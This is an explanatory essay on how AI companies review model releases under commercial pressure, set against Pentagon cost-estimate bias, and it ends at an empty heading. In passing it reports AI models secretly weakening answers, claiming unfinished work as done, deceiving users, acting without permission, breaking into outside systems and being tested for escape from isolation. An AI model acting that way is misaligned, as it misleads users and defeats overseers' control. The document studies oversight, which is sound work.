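# Internal review of AI releases under commercial competition

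## What internal review of an AI release is and how it can fail

In an internal review of an AI release, people inside the company examine a proposed release before the company decides whether to go ahead. The release is usually a new model, which engineers have trained on enormous amounts of text and other data. Customers will use it to write, program, do research or carry out long tasks with little supervision. Staff test the model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, somebody compiles the results, and somebody with authority approves or rejects the release.

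Companies mostly review their own AI releases. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, observe that at most AI laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. Governments sometimes step in, but the decision to launch still rests largely with the company, which makes its money from launches. When its reviewers say no to a launch, their employer loses time and probably money.

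The Pentagon had this difficulty before AI companies did. Before it pays for the full development of a weapon, specialists examine the plan and a senior official can refuse it. McNicol (2022), in *Root Causes of Cost Growth in Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, found that officials still often approved unrealistic plans. The Pentagon has decades of figures on what was promised for each programme and what it cost, so researchers can study a failure there that is hard to see in a young, private industry like AI.

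### From the training run to the launch

Suppose a company has just finished training a new model and plans to launch it in four weeks. The team that built the model picks the version it wants to ship. Testers then try to find out whether that version would help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, whether it lies about its own work, and whether it takes actions nobody authorised. Other staff, and sometimes outsiders, attack the safeguards, which are the filters and refusals that should stop misuse. Anthropic reports in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that its own teams, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the model launched in June 2026.

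Somebody then has to write up the results, some of which will go into a system card, the document in which a company reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. System cards can be very long, and the one for Fable 5 ran to 319 pages. The newsletter article *Grounded* describes a single paragraph on page 13 which disclosed that the model would give a weaker answer, without telling the user, when it detected certain requests about building advanced AI. Developers noticed within hours of the launch, and Anthropic apologised within two days. An executive who has a weekend to read a document of that length depends heavily on whoever wrote the summary.

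Safety, security and legal staff read the file next, and then the matter goes to whoever decides. Amazon's published rules, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), give a fair idea of the process. Testers report any result above the company's danger threshold to the chief security officer, legal counsel and the senior vice-president who runs the team that built the model. Senior leaders then approve the safeguards and decide whether to go ahead.

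Suppose that five days before launch, a tester finds that the model sometimes reports finishing work it has not done. Fixing the problem and retesting the model would take an extra week. What are the downsides of that delay?

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* puts Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.29 billion, or roughly $630 million a week. Delaying a release by a week would lose the company only the extra business that the new model would have brought in, because the older models stay on sale. That loss is presumably much less than $630 million, but nobody in the meeting can state it with confidence.

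Losing customers' business is a bigger worry. Most of Anthropic's customers pay by usage, the five largest account for about a quarter of its revenue, and its prospectus warns that large customers could reduce or stop their spending. Rivals can also move quickly. After the US government forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline, two Chinese competitors released new models within a day, and shares in one of them, Zhipu, closed up 33% the following Monday, according to the newsletter article *Investor and Informant*. A forced withdrawal is much harsher than a week's postponement, so this example is at the extreme of what a company might fear.

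A company's standing with investors can also change quickly. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in a week. The drop followed the disclosure of financial details, not a safety delay, but executives who have just seen it will be wary of giving investors another reason to worry. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) puts the company's cash on hand at $131 billion, so a week's delay could not bankrupt it, but it could put it behind its rivals. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the business will lose to them unless it uses AI to speed up its own AI research.

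### Submitters, approvers and the power to refuse

The submitter is the team or manager who wants approval and prepares the evidence for it. In the imagined release, that is the product team, using the testers' results. The approver is the person or body with authority to accept, change or refuse the proposal. Sign-off is the recorded approval from a named person or body that allows the release to go ahead. The Defense Acquisition University's guide *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)* describes the Pentagon's formal version, in which a designated official approves the programme's cost, schedule and performance figures, and a decision memorandum records the decision and what the programme must achieve before its next phase.

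The written record matters because committees easily lose track of who made a decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to write down, before acting, who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided, and whether the company could still undo the decision. The record would then show who overrode any warning.

Reviews also differ in what happens when the reviewer says no. An advisory review ends in a recommendation that the approver can ignore. A binding review holds the release until the reviewers are satisfied or someone changes the proposal. Before a rocket launch, for example, controllers poll every station, and a single "no-go" stops the countdown without the objector having to persuade anyone. Most organisations combine the two. At the Pentagon, the specialists only advised, but the official they advised could refuse approval.

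Binding review is not always stronger than advisory review. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the launch may never use their veto, which is why Rosenbacke and colleagues ask that the challenger's pay and promotion not depend on the decision going through. An adviser without a veto can have considerable influence if the approver must answer every objection in writing.

Internal review can stop a launch. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, and its head of safety systems told reporters that it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*. The launch had been days or weeks away. Staff had found that the model was more inclined to deceive users about its work and to act without permission, according to am730's *新一代AI模型「欺騙」傾向過高 OpenAI煞停發布*, a Hong Kong report that relays the *Wall Street Journal* and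 describes such delays as rare. Holding the model back was probably easier that week than it would normally have been. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its AI agents had entered government websites without authorisation, and its announcement came a day before AI executives were to meet the US president.

### Why the submitter knows more

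Economists study this situation in principal–agent theory, where one party acts on behalf of another, knows things the other cannot readily observe, and may want something different. The reviewer works from a file, while the submitter has worked with the model for months. The submitter chose how many attempts the model got at each test, which tools it could use and how to score partly correct answers, and remembers which tests the team ran twice.

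Reviewers could in principle reconstruct all of this, but the work is slow, and each choice looks defensible on its own. McNicol, who oversaw reviews of cost estimates at the Pentagon, gives the weight of an aircraft as a classic example. Analysts use weight to predict cost, so a slightly optimistic weight estimate makes the aircraft look cheaper. Such assumptions can have large effects and are often hard to detect and criticise effectively.

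*A Reduced Form Model of Cost Growth of Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (McNicol, 2019) describes how a manager might bias an estimate. The manager first judges what the figure must be for the programme to get funded, then changes assumptions, starting with those that are least risky to distort, until the estimate reaches that target. McNicol compares managers to drivers who are all somewhat tempted to speed, with the review process as the speed limit and the police. The comparison fits AI quite well, except that drivers know how fast they are going, while a team that believes in its model may not realise that its evidence is biased. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) describes the bias towards optimistic projections in weapons buying as often unintentional, and nothing suggests that AI engineers are less attached to their own work.

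### Porous review

A review is porous if it has the authority and staff to reject unrealistic claims but regularly lets them through.

A review has enough authority and staff if the reviewers and the approver, between them, could have caught the claim and acted on it. A lone reviewer with one afternoon and no access to the test data is hardly running a review at all, so that case does not count as a porous review. McNicol's Pentagon officials clearly meet this condition, since they had a formal mandate to insist on realistic plans and specialists to help them do it.

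"Unrealistic" has to mean unrealistic on the evidence that reviewers had or could have obtained at the time; otherwise every surprise would count. Applying this standard still takes judgement. In the mid-1990s Pentagon officials tried to define a realistic cost estimate as the midpoint of the range of likely costs, so that the true cost was equally likely to be higher or lower. The idea was sound, but the analysts lacked the time and resources to apply it. For AI, the equivalent would be comparing a claim such as "this safeguard stops nearly all attempts at misuse" with what a competent and disinterested tester would expect.

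"Regularly" makes porosity a property of a process over many decisions. Everyone approves something foolish once.

Releases go wrong in at least four other ways, and the remedies differ. One is that a company has no review, which seems most likely when it lets its own staff use a new model before any public launch. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that far less is known about how companies make those decisions, and that some researchers suspect internal rules for them are largely absent. The remedy is to create a review. Hiring reviewers would do little for a company whose review is porous, because it already has reviewers.

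A company can also have a competent review but release a model before the reviewers have judged it. A manager might label a new model a minor update so that the full tests do not apply, or launch it while the testers are still working.

Honest error under uncertainty is harder to distinguish from porosity. Testing cannot reveal everything, so a careful team can reach a reasonable conclusion that turns out to be wrong. Over many decisions, though, some models should prove safer than the reviewers thought and others less safe. Errors that nearly always favour approval, and that grow when approval is harder to win, need another explanation. McNicol found a similar pattern at the Pentagon, where the same methods and review produced much more accurate estimates in years when money was plentiful.

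The last case is an approver who understands the risk and accepts it openly. This may not be a failure of review, though people will call it one if harm follows. McNicol concedes that starting some programmes on very optimistic figures may have been reasonable, given that the alternatives were to cancel or shrink them. Whether review has failed depends on what the approver puts on record. An executive who writes "the safeguard probably fails one time in twenty, and we are launching because the likely harm is small" has accepted a risk, and a colleague, the board or a court can argue with the reasoning. If the same executive signs a statement that the safeguard is reliable, knowing that it is not, an unrealistic claim has passed review.

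### Three hard cases

A review may never have refused a release because teams know the reviewers are good and bring them only sound proposals. But a porous review, which lets unrealistic claims through, can produce the same record. In McNicol's data, which cover programmes approved up to 2009, the last explicit refusal at the Pentagon's main review came in the early 1990s, and the later overruns rule out the possibility that teams were bringing only sound proposals. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue for this reason that a review should not be judged by the number of stops. They would rather know how many decisions changed after a challenge.

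That measure can mislead when a review asks for small changes every time but never delays a launch. If any change counts, the company gets a perfect score. But the reviewers may have only softened a sentence in the system card and added a footnote, while leaving in an unrealistic claim that the model cannot help with a cyberattack. If this happens repeatedly, the review is porous, however many comments the reviewers wrote. If the small changes include tightening a filter that did not work or withdrawing a claim the tests could not support, the reviewers are doing their job. Even then, the absence of delays is a little suspicious. Some problems take longer to fix than the days left before launch, so a company that never delays a launch either leaves a lot of slack in its schedule or launches with some of those problems unfixed.

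When a chief executive overrules a correct warning, whether the review failed depends on who had the power to decide. If the company's own rules made the reviewers' refusal binding, the chief executive bypassed the review. If the reviewers were advisers, they did what the company asked of them, and the chief executive was the approver. A chief executive who answers the warning in writing and gives reasons for going ahead has openly accepted the risk, perhaps unwisely. One who ignores the warning and signs the optimistic claim has let that claim through, and if this happens regularly, the review as a whole is porous, even if every specialist in it was right. However, nobody knew on the day of the decision that the warning was correct, and the chief executive may have overruled nine others that came to nothing.

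### Judging the decision and not the result

Outcomes are a poor guide to how well internal review works, especially over a small number of releases. If a company's reviewers accept a 1% chance of serious harm from each release, have estimated it correctly, and the releases are independent, the company still has about an 18% chance of at least one such harm in twenty releases. If another company's reviewers accept the same 1% estimate but the true figure is 5%, it has about a 36% chance of completing twenty releases without serious harm, and its executives would then very likely point to their clean record.

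A bad first week proves little about whether the internal review of a release was sound. Three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to suspend foreign access, apparently because officials had learned of a way around the safeguards. Anthropic switched the model off for everyone, but said that the technique had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and that it had never expected the safeguards to resist every attack. Judging the review would require knowing what the testers had found before launch and what the people who signed off on the release believed about those findings.

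Rosenbacke and colleagues would judge a decision by whether the company disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered the warning in writing and did not retaliate against the critic. They add that judging by results has long been a problem in medicine, because a surgeon can keep the death rate down by refusing to operate on the sickest patients.

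## How AI companies decide whether to release a model

An outsider needs to know who saw the evidence, who gave advice and who made the choice in order to judge a release decision rather than its result. AI companies publish some of this information in their safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards that must exist before release. These frameworks change often. Anthropic issued five versions of its framework between February and July 2026, and OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its own.

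At OpenAI, a committee of senior staff advises on each important release and the chief executive decides. Anthropic relies more on a long published report about the risks of its models as a group, and involves its board and outsiders under certain conditions.

### OpenAI's advisers, chief executive and board

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The company tracks three model abilities that could lead to such harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can run a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target without help, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many heavily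 protected systems. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards for a High model before release, and for a Critical model even during development.

OpenAI reviews a new or updated release when it has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not cover. This includes every frontier model (one of the company's most advanced) that OpenAI plans to offer outside the company, and any major change to an older model, such as publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Minor updates are included only if they bring an unexpectedly large jump in ability. In doubtful cases, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different departments, decides whether the rules apply. A manager who wants to classify a new model as a minor update therefore needs the group's agreement, but only if someone raises a doubt.

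Each model under review then goes through automated tests. For each test, OpenAI sets a warning score in advance, and a model that reaches it may have reached a threshold. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests, because a determined attacker might find a way around the refusals. They treat the results as the minimum the model can do. The Safety Advisory Group receives the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model didn't reach the warning score on any test, the group may conclude that it is below High without investigating further. If the group is unsure, it can ask for a "deep dive", which might involve experts attacking the model or a study in a biology laboratory.

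OpenAI does not specify in the framework who writes the Capabilities Report. This gap matters because reviewers depend heavily on whoever prepares the evidence. The Preparedness team is the obvious candidate, but whether it still exists is disputed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains.

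A High model also needs a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the release could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. OpenAI wants the group's requests to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still dealing with the risk. That is probably good advice for a committee that needs the cooperation of product teams, but it also means that a reviewer who wants another month has to explain why a shorter delay would not be enough.

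The group only advises. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who makes final decisions within the group. Leadership can decide without the group, and OpenAI states explicitly that the group cannot "filibuster".

There is a reasonable case for that rule. If advisers could block a launch by never finishing their review, they could veto it without giving reasons, and one named decision-maker is easier to hold responsible than a committee. But the rule favours whoever wants to launch quickly. A worried group that wants more time five days before a launch cannot get it if the chief executive disagrees.

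The Safety and Security Committee is above the chief executive and belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. The committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse decisions. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they make safety and security decisions. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained that concession when they allowed OpenAI to restructure. It should help a director who wants to stop a profitable launch. However, the framework does not require anyone to show the committee a decision before launch, and reversing a launch is much harder than postponing one.

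For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish what it tested, the results for each tracked ability and its reasons for going ahead, with some redactions. If the model has crossed a High threshold, OpenAI also promises to describe the safeguards. The list does not include the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, so readers of a system card may not learn whether the chief executive followed it. Employees, however, can ask for the recommendation and a summary of the test results, within limits for sensitive information, and can report suspected breaches of the framework.

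The imagined model sometimes reports finishing work it has not done, but misleading users is not one of the three abilities the framework tracks. The flaw would matter under the framework if the model had reached High in any of them, because OpenAI then wants evidence that the model will not cause severe harm on its own initiative, and signs of deception weaken that evidence. If the model were below High in all three, the people running the launch would use their ordinary judgement to decide what to do about the flaw.

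A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, is meant to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, so it also covers smaller disasters, starting at about 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. It adds two risks: large-scale manipulation of people and loss of human control over a model. OpenAI commits to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning.

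This last commitment is perhaps the most useful one in the two documents for catching optimistic claims. If the written justification depends on a filter stopping nearly all attacks, and users get past the filter in the first week, nobody can later claim that the justification depended on something else. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees these risks for European purposes. For the details of who decides on a release, though, OpenAI refers readers back to the *Preparedness Framework*, which leaves the decision to the chief executive.

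### When a model arrives before the rules

The 2025 framework contained very little about how to make a Critical model safe. OpenAI wrote at the time that it had no such model and expected to update the text before it had one. It would halt further development of any model that reached the Critical level until it had specified suitable safeguards.

By August 2026, OpenAI had concluded that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity, and another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then began to rewrite its Preparedness Framework, paused two weeks of training intended to prepare models for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting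 its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that new monitoring alone adds about 20% to the computing required. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first Critical model and described the stronger safeguards it would need.

These expensive measures are evidence against the idea that OpenAI's review is only for show. But the staff who worked out what a Critical model needs knew which model their decision would affect, and presumably had some idea of its launch date. The standard would have been easier to trust if it had been written a year earlier, when no product depended on it.

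### Anthropic's risk reports

The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping the risk from its models at an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise in February and now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry.

Anthropic has also become less specific about tests. It writes that it cannot yet specify in detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It relies instead on what it calls a strong argument for safety, and concedes that one company's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's. This lets reviewers respond more freely to a danger that nobody foresaw, but it also makes it easier for those submitting a model to argue that a worrying result does not matter.

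Anthropic's policy lists four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, a third applies to AI systems with enough access and skill to sabotage important work, and the fourth concerns the automation of research. A model crosses the fourth threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic would also consider it crossed if AI progress had doubled in speed and automation was a plausible cause. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies the effective scale of training by 9, a year at double speed would multiply it by 81.

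The main product of the process is the Risk Report, in which Anthropic assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why it believes the benefits justify that danger. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out the case on misalignment (models pursuing aims that their makers did not intend) as eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide and that the company has thought of the important ways things could go wrong. A critic can attack each claim separately, which is much easier than arguing with a general assurance that a model is safe. Anthropic also lists reasons it might be mistaken, for instance that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. In one section, Anthropic's model Claude reviews the assessment, even though the assessment is about Claude models.

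A Risk Report describes the models as they stand when it is published, so it is not itself the sign-off for a particular launch. The rules for approving the report depend on the argument Anthropic uses. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains the rules introduced in February 2026. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints board members, must approve the report if the decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds to what other companies' models already pose.

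This trigger is well chosen because a company under competitive pressure will find it easy to believe the argument that "the others have released theirs anyway", and Anthropic has people further from the launch examine it. An independent outsider must also review the report if Anthropic has redacted it significantly and the model is "highly capable", which GovAI considers a very high bar. Anthropic says that in April it gave the Trust the power to request outside review and approve the reviewers, along with regular briefings.

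An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to keeping a responsible scaling officer, an executive responsible for making sure it follows the policy, and to letting staff report concerns anonymously. The 2026 policy describes its governance commitments as similar to the previous ones. Anonymous reporting is valuable because the person who knows that a team ran a test twice and reported the better score may be quite junior. It works less well in a team of four, where everybody can guess who wrote the complaint.

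| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Latest text | Version 2, April 2025; rewrite announced August 2026 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
| Main evidence | Capabilities Report and, for High models, Safeguards Report | Risk Report covering several models |
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Outside reviewers, under certain conditions |
| Who approves | Chief executive or a delegate | Board and Trust, if the case rests on marginal risk |
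| Who else can step in | Board can reverse the decision | Trust can request outside review |
| What the public sees | Test results and reasons for release, with redactions | Risk Report, with redactions |
| Route for staff concerns | Formal reporting policy; summaries on request | Anonymous reporting, in the earlier version |

### Who approves use inside the company

A company's staff normally use a new model before customers do. They may let it write code, run experiments or work for hours on the company's computers, sometimes with fewer restrictions than the customer version would have.

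OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) gives one of the fuller accounts of how a company decides whether to release a model. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, the company is least sure how the model will behave, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and tests the isolation by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. As a model gains access to more people and systems, OpenAI depends more on the model's good behaviour and on controls built around it. Since the Hugging Face break-in, the company has monitored every internal use in which a model can operate tools.

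The account is vaguer about who gives permission. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's safety committee, which could mean routinely or rarely. Under the 2025 framework, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision on important agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that are a substantial advance on earlier systems, even if only staff will use them. OpenAI does not specify who can approve smaller internal releases.

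Anthropic's August Risk Report has a section on the company's review of models before internal deployment. For several kinds of misalignment, Anthropic considers its own use of a model more likely to cause catastrophic harm than customers' use. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* explains that a model a company uses heavily in its own work, even one never released to customers, could interfere with how the company trains the next model and with the evidence reviewers will use to judge that model's safety.

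Internal use can also expose problems that tests miss. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described a model trained to work on hard problems for long periods. OpenAI gave a limited number of staff access and found new kinds of failure that its existing tests had not caught. Because the model was persistent, it had more chances to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests.

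This is a good argument for letting staff use a model before the public does. But it also means that whoever approved the internal release relied on tests that could not detect those failures. A company that treats internal use as a trial therefore needs to protect its own systems as if the tests had missed something.

Commercial pressure affects internal releases differently. No customer is waiting for them, and rivals and investors will not normally hear about a delay. But staff want the model because it makes them faster, and Mowshowitz interpreted Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the business depends on using AI to speed up AI research. Every engineer would therefore notice a week's delay, and the reviewers are probably using the model too.

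OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues for even earlier review. It says developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, the stage at which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally, these documents would be safety cases, the detailed arguments about risk that industries such as aviation and nuclear power use. OpenAI admits that it cannot yet make safety cases as rigorous as those industries do, and describes its guidelines as early.

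An advantage of earlier review is that reviewers are more likely to say no when the company has less to lose. A refusal before a training run means losing some computing time and changing plans, while a refusal five days before a launch means losing a finished product that the sales team may already have promised to customers. However, reviewers also know less at the earlier stage about what the model will be able to do.

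### How the published frameworks scored

Comparing companies is harder, because they describe their procedures in different terms and at different lengths. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, is the most systematic attempt. Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria. They took the criteria from practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and weighted some more heavily than others. For each score, they recorded quotations from the framework, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company can check the basis for any score it disputes.

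All the companies scored poorly. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scorers found that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. This counters the excuse that the standard is impossible, because some company had already published each of the commitments behind that score.

The difference was widest for governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. A company that combined the best existing practices would score 75%, while the median company scored 20%. For risk analysis, the figures were 39% and 17%. The scorers suggest that AI companies could borrow governance practices from older industries, whereas some methods for analysing AI risk do not exist yet. If that is right, weak governance is harder to excuse than weak risk analysis, because a company does not need a scientific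 breakthrough to write down who can stop a launch.

One criterion was a dedicated executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75%. Microsoft, Cohere and Abu Dhabi-based G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. The other eight companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, scored zero. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, in which staff from outside the process check whether the company followed its own rules. A zero shows that a company's framework does not commit it to having such people, though it may still have them.

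Go/no-go rules were also often vague. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development, and the scorers could not tell who had the final decision or a veto. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, is clear that the chief executive decides. That makes it easier to know whom to blame for a bad decision, but it doesn't make the advisers more independent of the chief executive.

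Risk tolerance, the amount of risk a company is prepared to accept, was among the weakest items, with every company scoring below 25%. The companies tended to use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without tying them to a measurable condition. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, has to judge whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If two reviewers agree that a release carries a 1% chance of such harm but disagree about whether that is acceptable, neither can show that the other has misread the rules. The decision then probably goes to whoever has more authority or patience, and an optimistic submitter only has to avoid a risk estimate that is obviously too high.

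Most companies also scored close to zero on looking for dangers they had not already listed. A company can follow a review designed around biological weapons and hacking exactly as written and still miss the problem that occurs. This is roughly what happened with OpenAI's long-running model in July.

The scores should be read with some caution. Siméon Campos, one of the scorers, was also the lead author of the scheme their criteria came from, so the scores partly reflect the scorers' own idea of good practice. The scorers acknowledge that grading involves judgement and that they looked more at whether a commitment was present than at how good it was. Anthropic has also replaced the version that ranked first. An overall score of 34% is best read as meaning that the company had put in writing about a third of what these researchers wanted to see. It doesn't measure how likely the company is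 to make a good decision.

### What the written rules leave out

A framework can establish that the Safety Advisory Group reads a report before a launch, but outsiders cannot learn from it whether the members had three weeks to read the report or one evening. They also cannot learn how often the chief executive has rejected the group's advice, or whether the members have learned to withhold advice that the chief executive would reject. Withheld advice is particularly hard to detect because leadership would appear to follow its experts every time.

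Organisations can also change without updating their documents. OpenAI and the *Financial Times* disagree about whether the company disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026, and readers cannot resolve this from the framework because OpenAI wrote it more than a year earlier.

A company's practice can also be stricter than its published commitments. By November 2026, OpenAI was monitoring all internal use of models with tools, which went well beyond what it had promised in 2025. A company may have good reasons to promise less than it does. Under a California law, for instance, it can be fined for breaking its own framework, so its lawyers will tend to prefer "may" to "will". Someone who judged companies only by their published commitments could therefore underrate a cautious company whose lawyers limit what it promises, or overrate a careless company with a well-written framework.

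Most of the people who could answer these questions work inside the companies. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that staff from four outside organisations would work within the company to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The Safety Advisory Group is supposed to know about all three before a launch, but the announced subjects do not include how the chief executive weighs the group's advice.

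## Competition for funding and optimistic estimates in Pentagon weapons programmes

Researchers can use the Pentagon's long record of promised and actual costs to test whether competition for money affects the estimates that pass review. If the approved estimates were honest forecasts, their accuracy should not depend much on how scarce money was in the year they were approved.

Pentagon weapons programmes underestimated their costs by much more in years when budgets were tight. McNicol, an economist at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that does research for the US government, attributes this to competition for funding, because a programme that looks cheaper is more likely to be funded.

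### Milestone B and the baseline

A major weapons programme goes through three phases. Engineers first develop and demonstrate the critical technologies, which usually takes one to four years. They then spend four to eight years turning the design into something a factory can build, making the production tools and testing early units. Production usually lasts five to fifteen years. A senior official must approve the start of each phase, and the Pentagon calls these approvals Milestones A, B and C.

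Milestone B, the review that opens full development, is normally the most thorough. It typically takes more than six months and involves hundreds of people. Managers care about it because a programme that passes usually gets its own line in the budget. Approval also fixes the baseline, the cost, schedule and performance figures against which the Pentagon measures later results. Officials may update the baseline later, but McNicol always measures from the original, so revisions don't hide overruns in his results.

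McNicol measures unit cost, which is everything the Pentagon spends on developing and buying a weapon divided by the number of finished units. McNicol excludes inflation and adjusts for changes in the number of units bought. Suppose the Pentagon plans to spend $2 billion developing an aircraft and $8 billion building 100 of them, or $100 million each. If it later buys only 50, and each still costs $80 million to build, the unit cost rises 20% to $120 million because the development cost is spread over fewer aircraft, even though the original estimates were correct. McNicol therefore estimates what each unit would have cost if the Pentagon had bought the original number, which in this example gives cost growth of zero.

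There is no similar adjustment for quality. If the Pentagon decides five years later that it wants a better radar, the price of the radar counts as cost growth, even if the original estimate was sound.

### Tight and loose funding periods

McNicol divides the years from 1965 to 2009 into tight and loose funding periods, or "busts" and "booms". The best measure of how hard programmes had to compete is probably the annual spending limits that the defence secretary gives the Army, Navy and Air Force, but the Pentagon doesn't publish them, so McNicol uses events that changed what officials could expect to spend for years afterwards. The table covers 156 programmes that had finished by about 2016, grouped by the fiscal year in which they passed Milestone B.

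| Year of approval | Funding | Event that marked the change | Programmes | Average cost growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965–80 | Tight | (start of the data) | 65 | 46% |
| 1981–86 | Loose | Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, 1979 | 35 | 18% |
| 1987–2002 | Tight | Deficit-reduction law, 1985 | 45 | 37% |
| 2003–09 | Loose | Attacks of September 11, 2001 | 11 | 2% |

The Vietnam War years count as tight even though the procurement budget was large, because much of the money went on munitions and on replacing equipment lost in combat, which left less for new programmes.

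Cost growth varied widely between programmes. McNicol's *Acquisition Policy, Cost Growth, and Cancellations of Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2018) reports that 14 of the 156 programmes at least doubled in unit cost, while 28 came in below their baselines. About a third of the programmes approved when funding was tight overran by more than half, compared with roughly 15% of those approved when it was loose.

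The 2% figure for the last period is the least reliable in the table. It comes from only 11 programmes, and a programme approved in 2008 could be included only if it finished quickly, which left little time for its costs to grow. McNicol's conference slides, *Post Milestone B Funding Climate and Cost Growth in MDAPs* (2017), include unfinished programmes and give average cost growth of 51% for the second tight period and 11% for the second loose one. With these figures, the loose-period estimates look less accurate, but the gap between the two periods widens from 35 points to 40.

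The sample also excludes programmes that the Pentagon cancelled before production. Rising costs contributed to some of those cancellations, so the averages probably understate how optimistic the original estimates were.

The same pattern appears in each service, so one service's accounting or a few disastrous aircraft could not have produced it. With unfinished programmes included, the 2018 report gives average cost growth of 59% in tight periods and 12% in loose ones for the Army, 61% and 16% for the Air Force, and 34% and 12% for the Navy. The gap was much smaller for joint programmes, at 36% and 29%, but there were only 23 of them.

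### Why forecasting error does not explain the gap

The cost of a weapon that nobody has built is hard to estimate. Analysts usually start from the cost of similar parts in older weapons, and they have to judge which older weapons are similar enough. Even a careful and honest analyst will sometimes be wrong by 40%.

Honest errors should largely cancel out over 45 programmes, so average cost growth of 37% suggests that the estimates were biased as well as uncertain.

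Average cost growth was much higher in tight funding periods than in loose ones, although analysts used the same methods in both and their estimates went through the same milestone review. McNicol considers this the best evidence against forecasting error as the main explanation. A programme can overrun by 150% but can't come in 150% under budget, so a few very large overruns will push the average above zero even if the typical estimate is sound. This asymmetry might account for some cost growth in every period, but it doesn't explain the difference between tight and loose periods.

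The comparison assumes that loose-period estimates were honest, but some may have been too high. In *Further Evidence on Program Duration and Unit Cost Growth* (2018), McNicol notes that about a third of the programmes approved in loose periods came in below their baselines, and suggests that officials may have used some of them as "banks", where they could safely hold money they expected to need elsewhere. If so, padding in loose periods explains part of the gap, but it can't explain overruns of 37% and 46% in tight ones.

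### How a manager can lower the estimate

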